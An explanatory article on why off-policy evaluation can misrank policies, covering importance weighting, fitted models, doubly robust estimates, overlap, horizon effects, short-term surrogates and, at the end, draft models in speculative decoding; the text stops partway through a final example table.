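# Why a policy can be misranked when it is scored on another policy's rollouts

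## What it means to score one policy on another's rollouts

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, describes a game played on a chain of ten positions. A move left gives the player 1 point and sends them back to the start. A move right gives nothing until the player reaches the last position, where each further move right gives 10 points. The paper compares a policy that nearly always goes left with one that nearly always goes right, using 1,000 records of a player who moved at random. A standard scoring method ranked the left-going policy first about 60% of the time, although that policy earns roughly a ninth as many points as the other.

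Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one decision rule, or policy, would do from records that a different one produced. Researchers use it where a live trial would be slow, expensive or dangerous. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) lists healthcare, education, robotics and recommendation systems among its uses. In online advertising, where live tests are scarce, *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes offline scores as a filter for choosing which candidates to test live. For this purpose, the order of the scores matters more than their accuracy, because if the order is wrong, the better candidate may never be tested.

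A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The choice can be random, so $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A trained model that makes repeated choices is a policy. A rollout is a record of the situations, actions and results in one run. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the policy that produced the rollouts (some sources call it the logging policy), and the target policy is the one being evaluated. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps over which results count. In the chain, the random mover is the behaviour policy, the left-going and right-going rules are target policies, and $H$ is 200.

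The true objective is the result that matters when a policy acts for itself over the full horizon. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, its value is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right].$$

The subscript means that $\pi$ chooses the actions, and so also affects which situations it meets later. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the plain sum is the case where that factor is 1.) In the chain, $J$ is about 198 for the left-going rule, since 99% of its 200 moves earn a point. For the right-going rule, $J$ is about 1,730, because the rule spends about 91% of its moves at the last position once it has had time to get there. A proxy metric is an easier or faster score used in place of $J$, such as clicks instead of purchases.

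### Which errors change the order

Write the error of a score as $e(\pi)=\text{score}(\pi)-J(\pi)$, and let A be truly better than B. The score misranks the two when $\text{score}(B)>\text{score}(A)$. Replace each score by $J+e$, move the terms around, and the condition becomes

$$e(B)-e(A) \;>\; J(A)-J(B).$$

The left side is the difference between the two errors, and the right side is the true gap between the two policies. The policies are misranked exactly when the left side is larger.

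A large error does not by itself change the ranking. If every policy's score is 500 points too low, the policies are still in the right order. But if A's score is 2 points too low and B's is 2 points too high, B will rank above A even when A is better by less than 4 points, and candidates for the same job are often close in value. Malmir and colleagues also note that bias that differs across candidates can distort their ranking.

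Some of the difference in errors is luck, and would be even if each policy had its own rollouts. Doroudi and colleagues compare a policy that always earns a small fixed reward with one that earns 1 point some of the time. If the fixed reward is 0.3 and the chance of the point is 0.4, the second policy is better on average, but it scores lower in 60% of comparisons that use one run of each. For the same reason, an unbiased score, whose errors average to zero over many sets of rollouts, can still rank the worse policy higher more than half the time.

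Another of their examples fits the inequality. A run lasts either 2 steps or 80, with equal chance. Policy X does well on the short runs and policy Y on the long ones. When each acts for itself, X earns about 1.39 per run and Y about 39.52. Importance weighting, which is unbiased here, gave median scores of 0.98 for X and 0.010 for Y on the rollouts of a random behaviour policy. The errors in these medians, −0.41 and −39.51, differ by 39.10, which is slightly more than the true gap of 38.13, so X scores higher than Y. The average error is still zero only because a very rare set of rollouts would give Y an enormous score.

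### Where unequal errors come from

The most obvious source of error is that the target policy would reach situations missing from the rollouts, which then give no evidence about what would have followed. According to Agarwal and Kakade's lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (2019), if the two policies systematically disagree in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, no method can in general avoid a bias of the order of $\varepsilon$. This error is therefore usually much smaller for a target policy that imitates the behaviour policy than for one that departs from it. Over many steps, one unfamiliar action can lead to a long stretch of unfamiliar situations, so some analyses express the error in terms of occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action.

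Censoring is a different problem, in which recording stops before the outcome is complete, so the recorded value is only a lower bound. *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients* defines an observation as right-censored at $c$ if its exact value is unknown except that it is at least $c$. Maintenance logs contain many such records because engineers replace working parts before they fail. Treating the lower bound as the full outcome undercounts whichever policy had more left to record. Giving complete records extra weight can compensate for the interrupted ones, under assumptions about why recording stopped.

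Truncation also loses the end of the rollout, but because the score's designer chose to count only the first part, even where the log contains the rest. If the data exist, the solution is to count more of the rollout. Unlike a truncated score, a censored record normally comes with a flag. *Estimation of reinforced urn processes under left-truncation and right-censoring* writes the record as a pair: the smaller of the true value and the cut-off, and a marker for which of the two it is, which an analyst can use.

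Finally, a proxy may measure something other than a policy's value. Ad engineers often judge a ranking model by how well it predicts clicks on logged ads, but Malmir and colleagues object that this accuracy does not estimate the value of the ads a new model would show. Clicks are themselves only a proxy for value. In a toy example by Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, a click is worth between 500 and 3,000 depending on which of the four listed items is clicked, but a click counter gives each item one point. Short-run proxies for long-run outcomes can work, but *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) warns that they generally need strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and may fail.

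The word "truncation" has two other meanings in this literature. Statisticians use it for cases that are missing from the data altogether. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a fleet of power transformers observed from 1980 onward, where units that failed before 1980 left no record, not even a lower bound. Uehara and colleagues call an importance-weighted estimate "truncated" when it limits extreme weights, which is also commonly called clipping.

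### Importance weighting

The three standard repairs all address the first source of error, the mismatch between the actions in the log and the actions the target policy would take. They don't correct a score that measures clicks instead of sales, or one that leaves out weeks of outcomes because it was truncated.

Importance weighting (also importance sampling, or inverse propensity scoring) counts each rollout more or less heavily according to how much likelier its actions are under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. If $G_i$ is the total reward of rollout $i$ and there are $n$ rollouts,

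$$\hat J_{\text{IW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

As a one-step example, suppose a shop shows each visitor one of two banners. Banner 1 always earns 5 and banner 2 always earns 10. The behaviour policy shows banner 1 with probability 0.8, so its value is 6. The target policy shows it with probability 0.2, so its value is 9. A visit with banner 1 gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a visit with banner 2 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the behaviour policy's log has eight visits with banner 1 and two with banner 2, the unweighted average is 6, which is the behaviour policy's value. The weighted average is (8 × 0.25 × 5 + 2 × 4 × 10)/10 = 9, which is the target policy's value.

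This works because the behaviour policy's probabilities cancel. Banner 2 turns up in the log with probability $\pi_b$, its weight is $\pi/\pi_b$, and the product is $\pi$. Over many logs the average is therefore right. Any single log, though, may contain too few or too many visits with banner 2:

| Banner 2 visits out of ten | Chance of such a log | Behaviour policy, plain average (true value 6) | Target policy, importance weighting (true value 9) | Target policy, self-normalised |
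|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5.0 | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.5 | 5.13 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 20% | 6.5 | 12.88 | 9.36 |

The first two rows cover 38% of all ten-visit logs. In both rows, plain importance weighting ranks the target policy below the behaviour policy, even though the target policy would beat it by half.

The last column comes from the self-normalised form, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts:

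$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights should average 1. In the log with a single banner 2 visit they average 0.625, and the division corrects for this. It also introduces some bias, so the self-normalised score averages about 8.5 over all ten-visit logs instead of 9. The reduction in variance can far outweigh the increase in squared bias. For rankings of 14 items, *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that self-normalising one importance-weighted estimate raised its squared bias from about 1 to 4 and cut its variance from 314 to 6.5.

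Self-normalising the weights also ensures that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is preferred. Plain weighting lacks this property. In the banner example, subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't make either policy better relative to the other, but on the log with one banner 2 visit, plain weighting now gives the target 3.88 against 3.5, which corrects the order it previously got wrong. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) attributes this to the same cause, weights that do not average 1 in the sample.

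Still, lower error is no guarantee of a better order. In the ten-position chain, self-normalised weighting put the left-going rule first about 95% of the time, against 60% for the plain form. A random mover needs ten moves right in a row to collect even one 10-point reward, so the log hardly contains what the right-going rule would earn, and rescaling the weights cannot add it. (With 200 steps the weights are also products of 200 ratios, and their spread grows exponentially with the horizon.)

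Clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit, also reduces variance at the expense of bias, and here it biases only the target policy's score. With a limit of 2, the perfectly representative log of eight and two gives the target policy a score of 5. The behaviour policy's own weights are all 1, so its score stays at 6 and it ranks first. In general, clipping most affects the scores of the policies that differ most from the behaviour policy.

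### A fitted model of outcomes

Instead of reweighting rewards, one can predict them. Fit a model $\hat q(s,a)$ of the reward that follows action $a$ in situation $s$, then average its predictions over the actions the target policy would choose:

$$\hat J_{\text{OM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat q(s_i,\pi),\qquad \hat q(s,\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat q(s,a).$$

When there are several steps, $\hat q_t(s,a)$ has to predict the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the horizon, assuming the target policy chooses every action after $a$. Machine-learning researchers call this the direct method.

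This method has the advantage of not needing a record of the behaviour policy's probabilities. Malmir and colleagues point out that at Meta, auctions, caching and audience targeting come after the ranking model, and nobody logs the resulting probabilities. The estimates are also usually steadier, because the method doesn't divide by small probabilities. When banners always earn the same amount, any log with at least one visit of each kind gives a perfect model and a score of exactly 9.

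This method assumes that the model is accurate in the places the target policy visits. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) observe in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that people typically fit the model without knowing the target, so it may be accurate mainly in places the target never visits. Suppose the shop's model, after seeing mostly banner 1, predicts 7 for banner 2. The target policy then scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6, which is 2.4 too low, while the behaviour policy scores 5.4, which is only 0.6 too low. The target still ranks first, but it would rank second if the model predicted less than 5 for banner 2. A larger log may not help because, as Agarwal and Kakade note, a straight-line fit to a strongly curved reward stays wrong however many records go into it.

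### The doubly robust combination

The third repair starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct the model's mistakes on the logged actions. For one step,

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(s_i,\pi)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The shop's faulty model, fitted on separate data, is right about banner 1 and 3 too low about banner 2, so each banner 2 visit in a log of ten adds 4 × 3/10 = 1.2 to the starting figure of 6.6. The four logs in the table give 6.6, 7.8, 9.0 and 10.2. The average over all logs is 9, as with plain weighting, but the scores vary much less, and the target policy stays ahead in all four. If instead the model is right and the recorded probabilities are wrong, the corrections are all zero and the score is 9 whatever the weights. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if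 either the model or the recorded probabilities are right, though nothing guarantees this when both are wrong.

For longer rollouts the same correction applies at every step. With $\lambda_t$ for the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$, and $\hat q_{H+1}=0$,

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q_1(s_{i,1},\pi)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lambda_{i,t}\big(r_{i,t}+\hat q_{t+1}(s_{i,t+1},\pi)-\hat q_t(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big].$$

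The inner bracket is the surprise at step $t$: what happened, plus what the model now expects, minus what it expected before.

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) shows the benefit of the doubly robust score in a benchmark on choosing which share of a population to treat under a budget. When Li replaced the exact behaviour probabilities with estimates, plain importance weighting went from failing in 6.3% of the test settings to failing in 37–63% of them, while the doubly robust score barely changed. But Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently best. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating agreement among methods as a diagnostic only, since the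 methods share assumptions and can all be wrong together.

### Overlap

All three methods assume that the reward in each case depends on the action taken in that case and not on actions taken in others. They also assume that the log records everything that both influenced the behaviour policy's choice and affects the outcome. If doctors gave a drug to the patients who looked sickest, but the chart doesn't record how they looked, all three methods will make the drug seem worse than it is.

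The assumption that fails most often in the cases of interest here is overlap. The behaviour policy must sometimes take the actions the target policy would take:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_b(a\mid s)>0.$$

Without overlap, the cancellation behind importance weighting fails, because an action with $\pi_b=0$ never enters the log and so can't be reweighted. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the estimate is then too low by exactly the value the target policy would earn on the missing actions. In their example, three items can be shown in six orderings. The old system always shows the same one, which the new policy would show 10% of the time, so everything the new policy earns in the other 90% counts as zero. The more a policy would earn on the missing actions, the more the estimate understates its value. A fitted model can work with less overlap, as Uehara and colleagues explain for linear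 models, because it extends a pattern from the logged actions to the missing ones. This requires the pattern to hold for the missing actions too, which can't be checked from the log.

Overlap is also a matter of degree. A common measure is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all weights are the same and falls as a few rollouts take up more of the total weight. In the banner log of eight and two it is 3.1, so the ten visits carry about as much information as three. Li varied how far the behaviour policy's choices agreed with the target's, and importance weighting failed in 8%, 13% and 32% of settings as agreement fell, even though no weight exceeded 50. The effective sample size was good at telling risky logs from safe ones, but Li found it weak at ranking candidate policies within a single log, which is what most practitioners need to do.

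Whoever controls the behaviour policy can improve overlap before collecting data. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a target policy that recommends only the ten best. A behaviour policy that concentrated on ten probable favourites gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as uniformly random recommendations gave from 100,000. Designing such a policy requires some idea of what the target policy will choose. They also prove that choosing uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error when both the target and the rewards are unknown.

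## A policy that pays off late, scored on one that never waits

The ten-position chain from Doroudi and colleagues combines several sources of error. The invented game below separates them and is small enough to work out by hand. It has four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and every run starts at level 0. Below level 3, the player has two actions. Harvesting gives a reward of 1 and sends the player back to level 0. Investing gives a reward of 0 and moves the player up one level. Level 3 has a single action, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves the player there.

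Policy H always harvests. Policy I invests three times and then collects 2 at every step. Since H now names a policy, let $T$ be the horizon. Nothing here is random, so

$$J_T(\text{H})=T,\qquad J_T(\text{I})=2(T-3)\quad\text{for } T\ge 3.$$

| Steps counted | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H earns | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| I earns | 0 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 34 |

The two policies tie at six steps, the crossover horizon. A score that counts only the first five steps puts H ahead, which is the wrong ranking if the true objective covers 20 steps. This error occurs even when each policy is scored on its own rollouts, and collecting more rollouts doesn't correct it.

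Discounting can have the same effect. If each reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as it would have one step earlier, H is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ over an endless run and I is worth $2\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. I is worth more when $\gamma^3$ is above 1/2, or $\gamma$ above about 0.794. At $\gamma=0.9$ the values are 10 for H and 14.6 for I. At $\gamma=0.75$ they are 4 and 3.4, so H ranks first, although I earns twice as much per step from the fourth step onward.

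### Scoring I on H's rollouts

This time all 20 steps count, but H produces the rollouts. An analyst who knows the reward for every action scores each policy by adding up the immediate rewards of the actions it would choose in the recorded situations. H's rollouts contain only level 0, where I's action earns 0 and H's earns 1, so I scores 0 and H scores 20. Over 1,000 steps, I still scores 0 and H scores 1,000, although I would actually earn 1,994. A longer horizon increases the error because every recorded step is at level 0, where I spends only one step.

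Scoring on I's rollouts doesn't help either. They contain levels 0, 1 and 2 once each, then level 3 seventeen times. I scores 34, which is correct, but H scores 37, from three harvests and seventeen rewards at a level H would never have reached. Harvesting earns a reward 1 higher than investing wherever there is a choice, so this kind of score can't rank I above H on any log.

A more careful analyst might change one or two of H's actions and follow the real consequences. If H invests once and then goes back to harvesting, it earns 19 instead of 20. If it invests twice, it earns 18. The first two investments are worthwhile only if a third immediately follows, so testing these small changes would also lead the analyst to keep H unchanged.

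### Waiting for a matching rollout

Suppose instead that the behaviour policy invests with probability 0.1 and harvests with probability 0.9 wherever it has a choice. Overlap now holds, and importance weighting is right on average. The behaviour policy makes I's three opening investments with probability 0.001, so a rollout that begins with them gets a weight of 1,000 for I. All other rollouts get a weight of 0, because they contain a harvest that I would not have made.

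A matching rollout earns 34. In a log of 500 rollouts, each match therefore adds 1,000 × 34/500 = 68 to I's score.

| Matching rollouts in the log | Chance | Score for I (true value 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 68 |
| 2 | 8% | 136 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 204 or more |

No log of 500 rollouts can give policy I's true value. Policy H is much easier to score because about 61 of the 500 rollouts harvest all the way through. Each of these has a weight of 8.2, and H's score usually lands within 2 or 3 points of 20. Policy I ranks below H whenever no rollout matches it, which happens 61% of the time. A log would need about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one match.

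Self-normalising the weights helps only if at least one rollout matches I. The estimate is then exactly 34, because every matching rollout has the same return. With no match, the estimate is zero divided by zero, so I gets no score. Another common refinement, per-decision weighting, multiplies each reward only by the probability ratios up to that step, because later actions can't affect earlier rewards. But I gets no reward until its three investments are over, so each of its rewards still carries the full weight of 1,000. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed more generally that over a finite horizon this refinement need not reduce the variance.

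### Joining pieces of different rollouts

Importance weighting discards useful evidence here. A rollout that harvests nine times and then invests three times in a row gets a weight of 0 for I because of its opening, even though it shows exactly what the reward is at level 3. About 8 of the 500 rollouts reach level 3 at some point, but on average only 0.5 per log get there by I's route.

A fitted model can use all eight. The simplest is a table of what followed each action at each level, and I needs only four of its rows:

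| Level | Action | Times in a typical log | Pay | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | invest | 900 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | invest | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | invest | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | collect | 70 | 2 | 3 |

Following I through the table gives three zeros and seventeen payments of 2, for a total of 34. Evidence for different rows can come from different rollouts, none of which has to open with three investments. Fewer than one log in 2,000 lacks a payment at level 3. Using the table also corrects the step-by-step comparison at level 0, because harvesting once and then following I earns 1 + 32 = 33, whereas investing immediately earns 34.

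The joining is justified by the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the player got there. If level 3 gave a reward of 2 only to players who had harvested before, and 0.5 to everyone else, policy I would earn 8.5, less than half of what H earns. But nearly all the rollouts that reach level 3 include an earlier harvest, and in 61% of logs the table would still give policy I exactly 34. The analyst could add "has harvested before" to the description of the situation, if the log allows it, but the estimate would then again depend on finding a rollout with policy I's opening.

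If the log comes from H alone, the table has one row, for harvesting at level 0, and the entry for investing is whatever the analyst's software fills in. If it fills in 0 per step, I scores 0. If it uses the average recorded reward of 1, I ties with H at 20, and if it uses 2, I scores 40. The log contains no evidence for choosing among these values. The doubly robust method leaves the score unchanged because it corrects the model only on logged actions with a positive weight, and every weight for I is 0.

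Small errors in a fitted model accumulate over long horizons. Suppose the model wrongly gives the rewards at level 3 a 10% chance of ending for good after each step. I's predicted value drops from 34 to 16.7, below H's 20. In the benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues, modelling the environment worked well on small tabular tasks with plenty of data. On more complex tasks it tended to do poorly and could be among the worst of the direct methods, which predict outcomes instead of reweighting them. In a 1,000-step Atari driving game, no direct method clearly beat averaging the behaviour policy's rewards.

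### How the weights grow with the horizon

I's weight stops at 1,000 because there is nothing to choose at level 3. H's weight grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at every step, from 8.2 after 20 steps to about 38,000 after 100. In a log of 500 rollouts of 100 steps each, an average of 0.013 rollouts would match H, even though H agrees with the behaviour policy nine times out of ten. Both policies would score 0 on about 60% of such logs.

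Jiang and Xie (2025) give the general rule in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If no action is more than $C$ times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, the weight of a $T$-step rollout can reach $C^T$, and the number of rollouts required for their accuracy guarantee grows in the same proportion. This growth is harmless only when $C$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/T$, which restricts the method to target policies very close to the behaviour policy. The growth also has little to do with how hard the problem is. In their example, there is one situation with two actions, and the behaviour policy picks between them at random. A modest log is enough to learn about both actions, yet the weight for a policy that always picks the same one doubles at every step and passes a million after 20 steps.

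Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calculated the growth exactly for a simulated home-visiting programme, in which a policy decides each period whether a family gets an extra visit:

| Horizon | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the whole-rollout weight | 2.8 | 14.4 | 256 | 73,000 | 5.8 billion |
| Variance of the state ratio | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 2.92 | 6.28 |

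Rawat also tried estimating the first row from 100,000 simulated runs. The estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, although the true variance cannot fall between them. The runs responsible for most of the variance are too rare to turn up in the sample, so the spread of the weights in a real log may look reassuringly small to an analyst who checks it. In another of Rawat's examples, about replacing engines, only one of twelve four-step rollouts ended with a positive weight. That rollout produced the whole estimate of 2.97, against a true value of 2.05. Extremely large values are easier to notice. In the experiments of *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), importance-sampling values often grew too large for the computer's number format and became infinite.

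The method in the second row of the table solves this problem by reweighting single steps instead of whole rollouts. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which gave the problem its name, multiplies two ratios to get each step's weight. The first is the share of time the target policy spends in that situation divided by the behaviour policy's share, and the second is the ordinary ratio for the action taken there. In the paper's example, the situations form a circle, and the behaviour policy mostly moves clockwise while the target policy mostly moves anticlockwise, so whole-rollout weights become extremely large. But each policy visits every point equally often, so the first ratio is always 1 and only the action ratio remains.

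In the investing game, policy I spends 85% of its 20 steps at level 3, while the behaviour policy spends 0.7% there. Each payment at level 3 therefore gets a weight of about 122 instead of 1,000, and all eight rollouts that reach level 3 contribute to the score. If these shares are known, the standard error of policy I's score on 500 rollouts falls from 48 to 14. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the target policy's shares from the logged transitions, which adds error.

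This approach depends on the Markov assumption, just as the fitted table does, and on the behaviour policy visiting every situation that the target policy visits. When both conditions hold, as Rawat explains, the achievable error can grow polynomially with the horizon. Without the Markov assumption, it can grow exponentially, even for the best possible method. A delivery service's logs, for instance, don't record customers' opinions of the service, which influence their future orders. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, a paper by Uber's researchers, therefore estimates only how long-run value would change if the present rate of delays moved slightly. Staying close to the behaviour policy keeps the estimate stable, but this method couldn't estimate the value of a policy as different as I is from H.

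A large difference between the two policies can hurt accuracy more than a long horizon does. Voloshin and colleagues started with a short task and similar policies, then either lengthened the task or made the policies less similar. Both changes raised the largest possible weight equally, but the longer task made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while the less similar policies made them about 100 times less accurate.

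### Estimating long-run value from a short trial

Sometimes we can run the new policy itself, but only for part of the horizon. Policy I has earned no reward after two steps, so extrapolating from those steps to the full horizon gives an estimated return of 0.

The usual remedy is a surrogate, a short-term measurement used to predict the long-term result. The relationship between the two is estimated from older, longer records. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) name two assumptions behind this approach, comparability and surrogacy. Comparability means that the relationship in the old data still holds in the new trial. Surrogacy, as *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) defines it, means that the action affects the long-term reward only through the short-term measurements.

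The game shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose the surrogate is the level reached after two steps, and the old data are the 0.1-investing policy's rollouts. In those rollouts, a player with 18 steps left goes on to earn an average of 16.3 from level 0 and 18.2 from level 2. H has already earned 2, so its predicted total is 18.3, which ranks it above I, which has earned nothing and has a predicted total of 18.2. The prediction undervalues level 2 because the old policy usually harvested there, whereas I never does. If the trial runs one step longer, it ranks the two correctly, with 34 for I and 18.4 for H, because at level 3 it no longer matters which policy is playing.

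Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, argue that surrogacy cannot reasonably hold for any treatment that continues after the measurements, such as a medicine taken daily or a permanent change to a website. They use doubly robust methods from off-policy evaluation instead. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) point out in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* that the situations that matter later may not come up during a short trial. Here, for example, two steps of I include no visit to level 3.

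Nam and colleagues therefore combine the first steps of a new policy with full-length records of older ones. In simulators of HIV treatment and kidney dialysis, this predicted long-run value better than the alternatives when the trial was short. Projecting the latest reward forward worked very well for HIV once a quarter of the horizon had passed, but poorly for dialysis. But the old records must include outcomes like the new policy's. When the researchers trained their basic method only on batteries that had lasted fewer than 700 charging cycles, its accuracy at classifying new batteries as short-lived or long-lived fell from 87% to 27%. A second version, which adjusted a shared model of how batteries age, stayed at 75%.

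The choice of measurement also matters. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) treats this choice as a problem of experimental design and derives conditions under which a short experiment and existing observational data together identify the long-term effect. For example, in a three-step trial of I that records only pay, H leads 3 to 0. Recording the level as well provides the information needed to reverse that order.

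Two papers offer evidence on how often real policies behave like I. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions from 14 days of data with results measured on day 63 in 200 experiments at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. However, the predictions identified 79% of the changes that were clear successes on day 63 by one figure and 65% by another, so they would have missed at least a fifth of the long-run winners.

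The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list look a lot like investing. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users, who were more active by most metrics after one month but less active after two years.

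A short trial can badly misestimate the size of an effect even when it gets the sign right. In Uber's simulated delivery market, a 28-day experiment that switched extra courier supply on and off every three hours measured a 2.4% gain in customer value. The true long-run gain from keeping the extra supply was 10.9%. Uber's method, which combined the experiment's effect on delays with an estimate of the long-run harm from delays, gave 10.7%.

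Hartog and colleagues use 196 past experiments at DoorDash to predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, by matching it to earlier experiments whose effects started out similarly. This avoids assuming surrogacy for individual customers, but it needs an archive that contains similar cases. Sigerson and colleagues warn that platforms tend to stop experiments that are obviously doing badly, which leaves fewer long records of policies with poor early results. A platform that did this would stop I during its first five steps, and late payoffs would then look rarer in its archive than they are.

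## Two draft models: fewer first tokens accepted, more text accepted

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full run of the model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a way to speed this up with a second, much smaller model, called the draft model, which predicts the next few tokens. The large model, called the target model, then checks all the predictions in a single run. This takes little longer than producing one token, because large models often spend more time moving data through memory than doing arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, the target model needed only nine runs to write a 38-token sentence. With this method, an 11-billion-parameter model for translation and summarisation ran two to three times as fast as its standard implementation.

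A draft model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Developers often judge draft models on text that the target model wrote, which makes the target model the behaviour policy and the draft model the policy under evaluation. The policy under evaluation is often called the "target policy", but in this section "target" always means the target model.

### One round of guessing and checking

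Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the target model gives to token $v$ after the text so far, and $q(v)$ the probability that the draft model gives it. One round goes as follows:

1. The draft model samples $\gamma$ tokens one after another, each time taking its own earlier guesses into account.
2. The target model computes $p$ at every one of those positions in a single run.
3. Working from left to right, the algorithm accepts each guess $v$ with probability $\min(1,\,p(v)/q(v))$.
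4. At the first rejection, it discards all later guesses, since they continued from a token that is no longer there. It draws a replacement for the rejected token with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\,p(v)-q(v))$.
5. If every guess survives, the same run of the target model supplies one extra token.

A round therefore adds between 1 and $\gamma+1$ tokens to the text.

The replacement rule ensures that the output follows the target model's distribution exactly. Suppose only two tokens exist, A and B. The target model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the draft model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The draft model guesses A in 70% of rounds, and the algorithm accepts 5/7 of these guesses, so it accepts an A in 50% of rounds. It accepts every guess of B, which adds 30%. In the remaining 20%, it rejects an A and replaces it with B, the only token the draft model guesses too rarely, which brings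 B to 50% as well. In general, token $v$ appears with probability $\min(p,q)+\max(0,p-q)=p$.

A bad draft model can therefore slow generation but not make the text worse, so comparing two draft models only requires counting the tokens accepted from each.

### From acceptance rate to accepted length

The acceptance rate at one position is the chance that the guess there survives. To get it, multiply the chance of guessing each token by the chance of accepting it, and add up:

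$$a=\sum_v q(v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)=\sum_v \min\{p(v),q(v)\}.$$

This is the overlap between the two distributions. It equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no token in common.

The accepted length $L$ is the number of guesses that survive in one round. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{k=1}^{\gamma}P(L\ge k),$$

because a round with two accepted tokens counts once under $k=1$ and once under $k=2$. The first term is the acceptance rate at the first position, $a_1$. For the second, both guesses have to survive, and the chance of that depends on what the first one was. Write $m_1(v)=\min\{p_1(v),q_1(v)\}$ for the chance that the draft model guesses $v$ first and has it accepted, and $a_2(v)$ for the acceptance rate at the position after $v$. Then

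$$P(L\ge 2)=\sum_v m_1(v)\,a_2(v).$$

Leviathan and colleagues simplify this by assuming that every guess has the same chance $\alpha$ of being accepted, independently of the others. A round then yields $(1-\alpha^{\gamma+1})/(1-\alpha)$ tokens on average, including the one that the target model supplies. With two guesses per round ($\gamma = 2$), the average is 2.44 tokens when $\alpha$ is 0.80 and 2.57 when it is 0.85. Under this assumption, a higher acceptance rate always produces more text per round on average.

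### The example

Tian (2026), in *REAL Loss*, gives a case where the draft model with fewer accepted first tokens has more text accepted. There are again two tokens, A and B, and each round has two guesses.

| Probability of A, B | Target model | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
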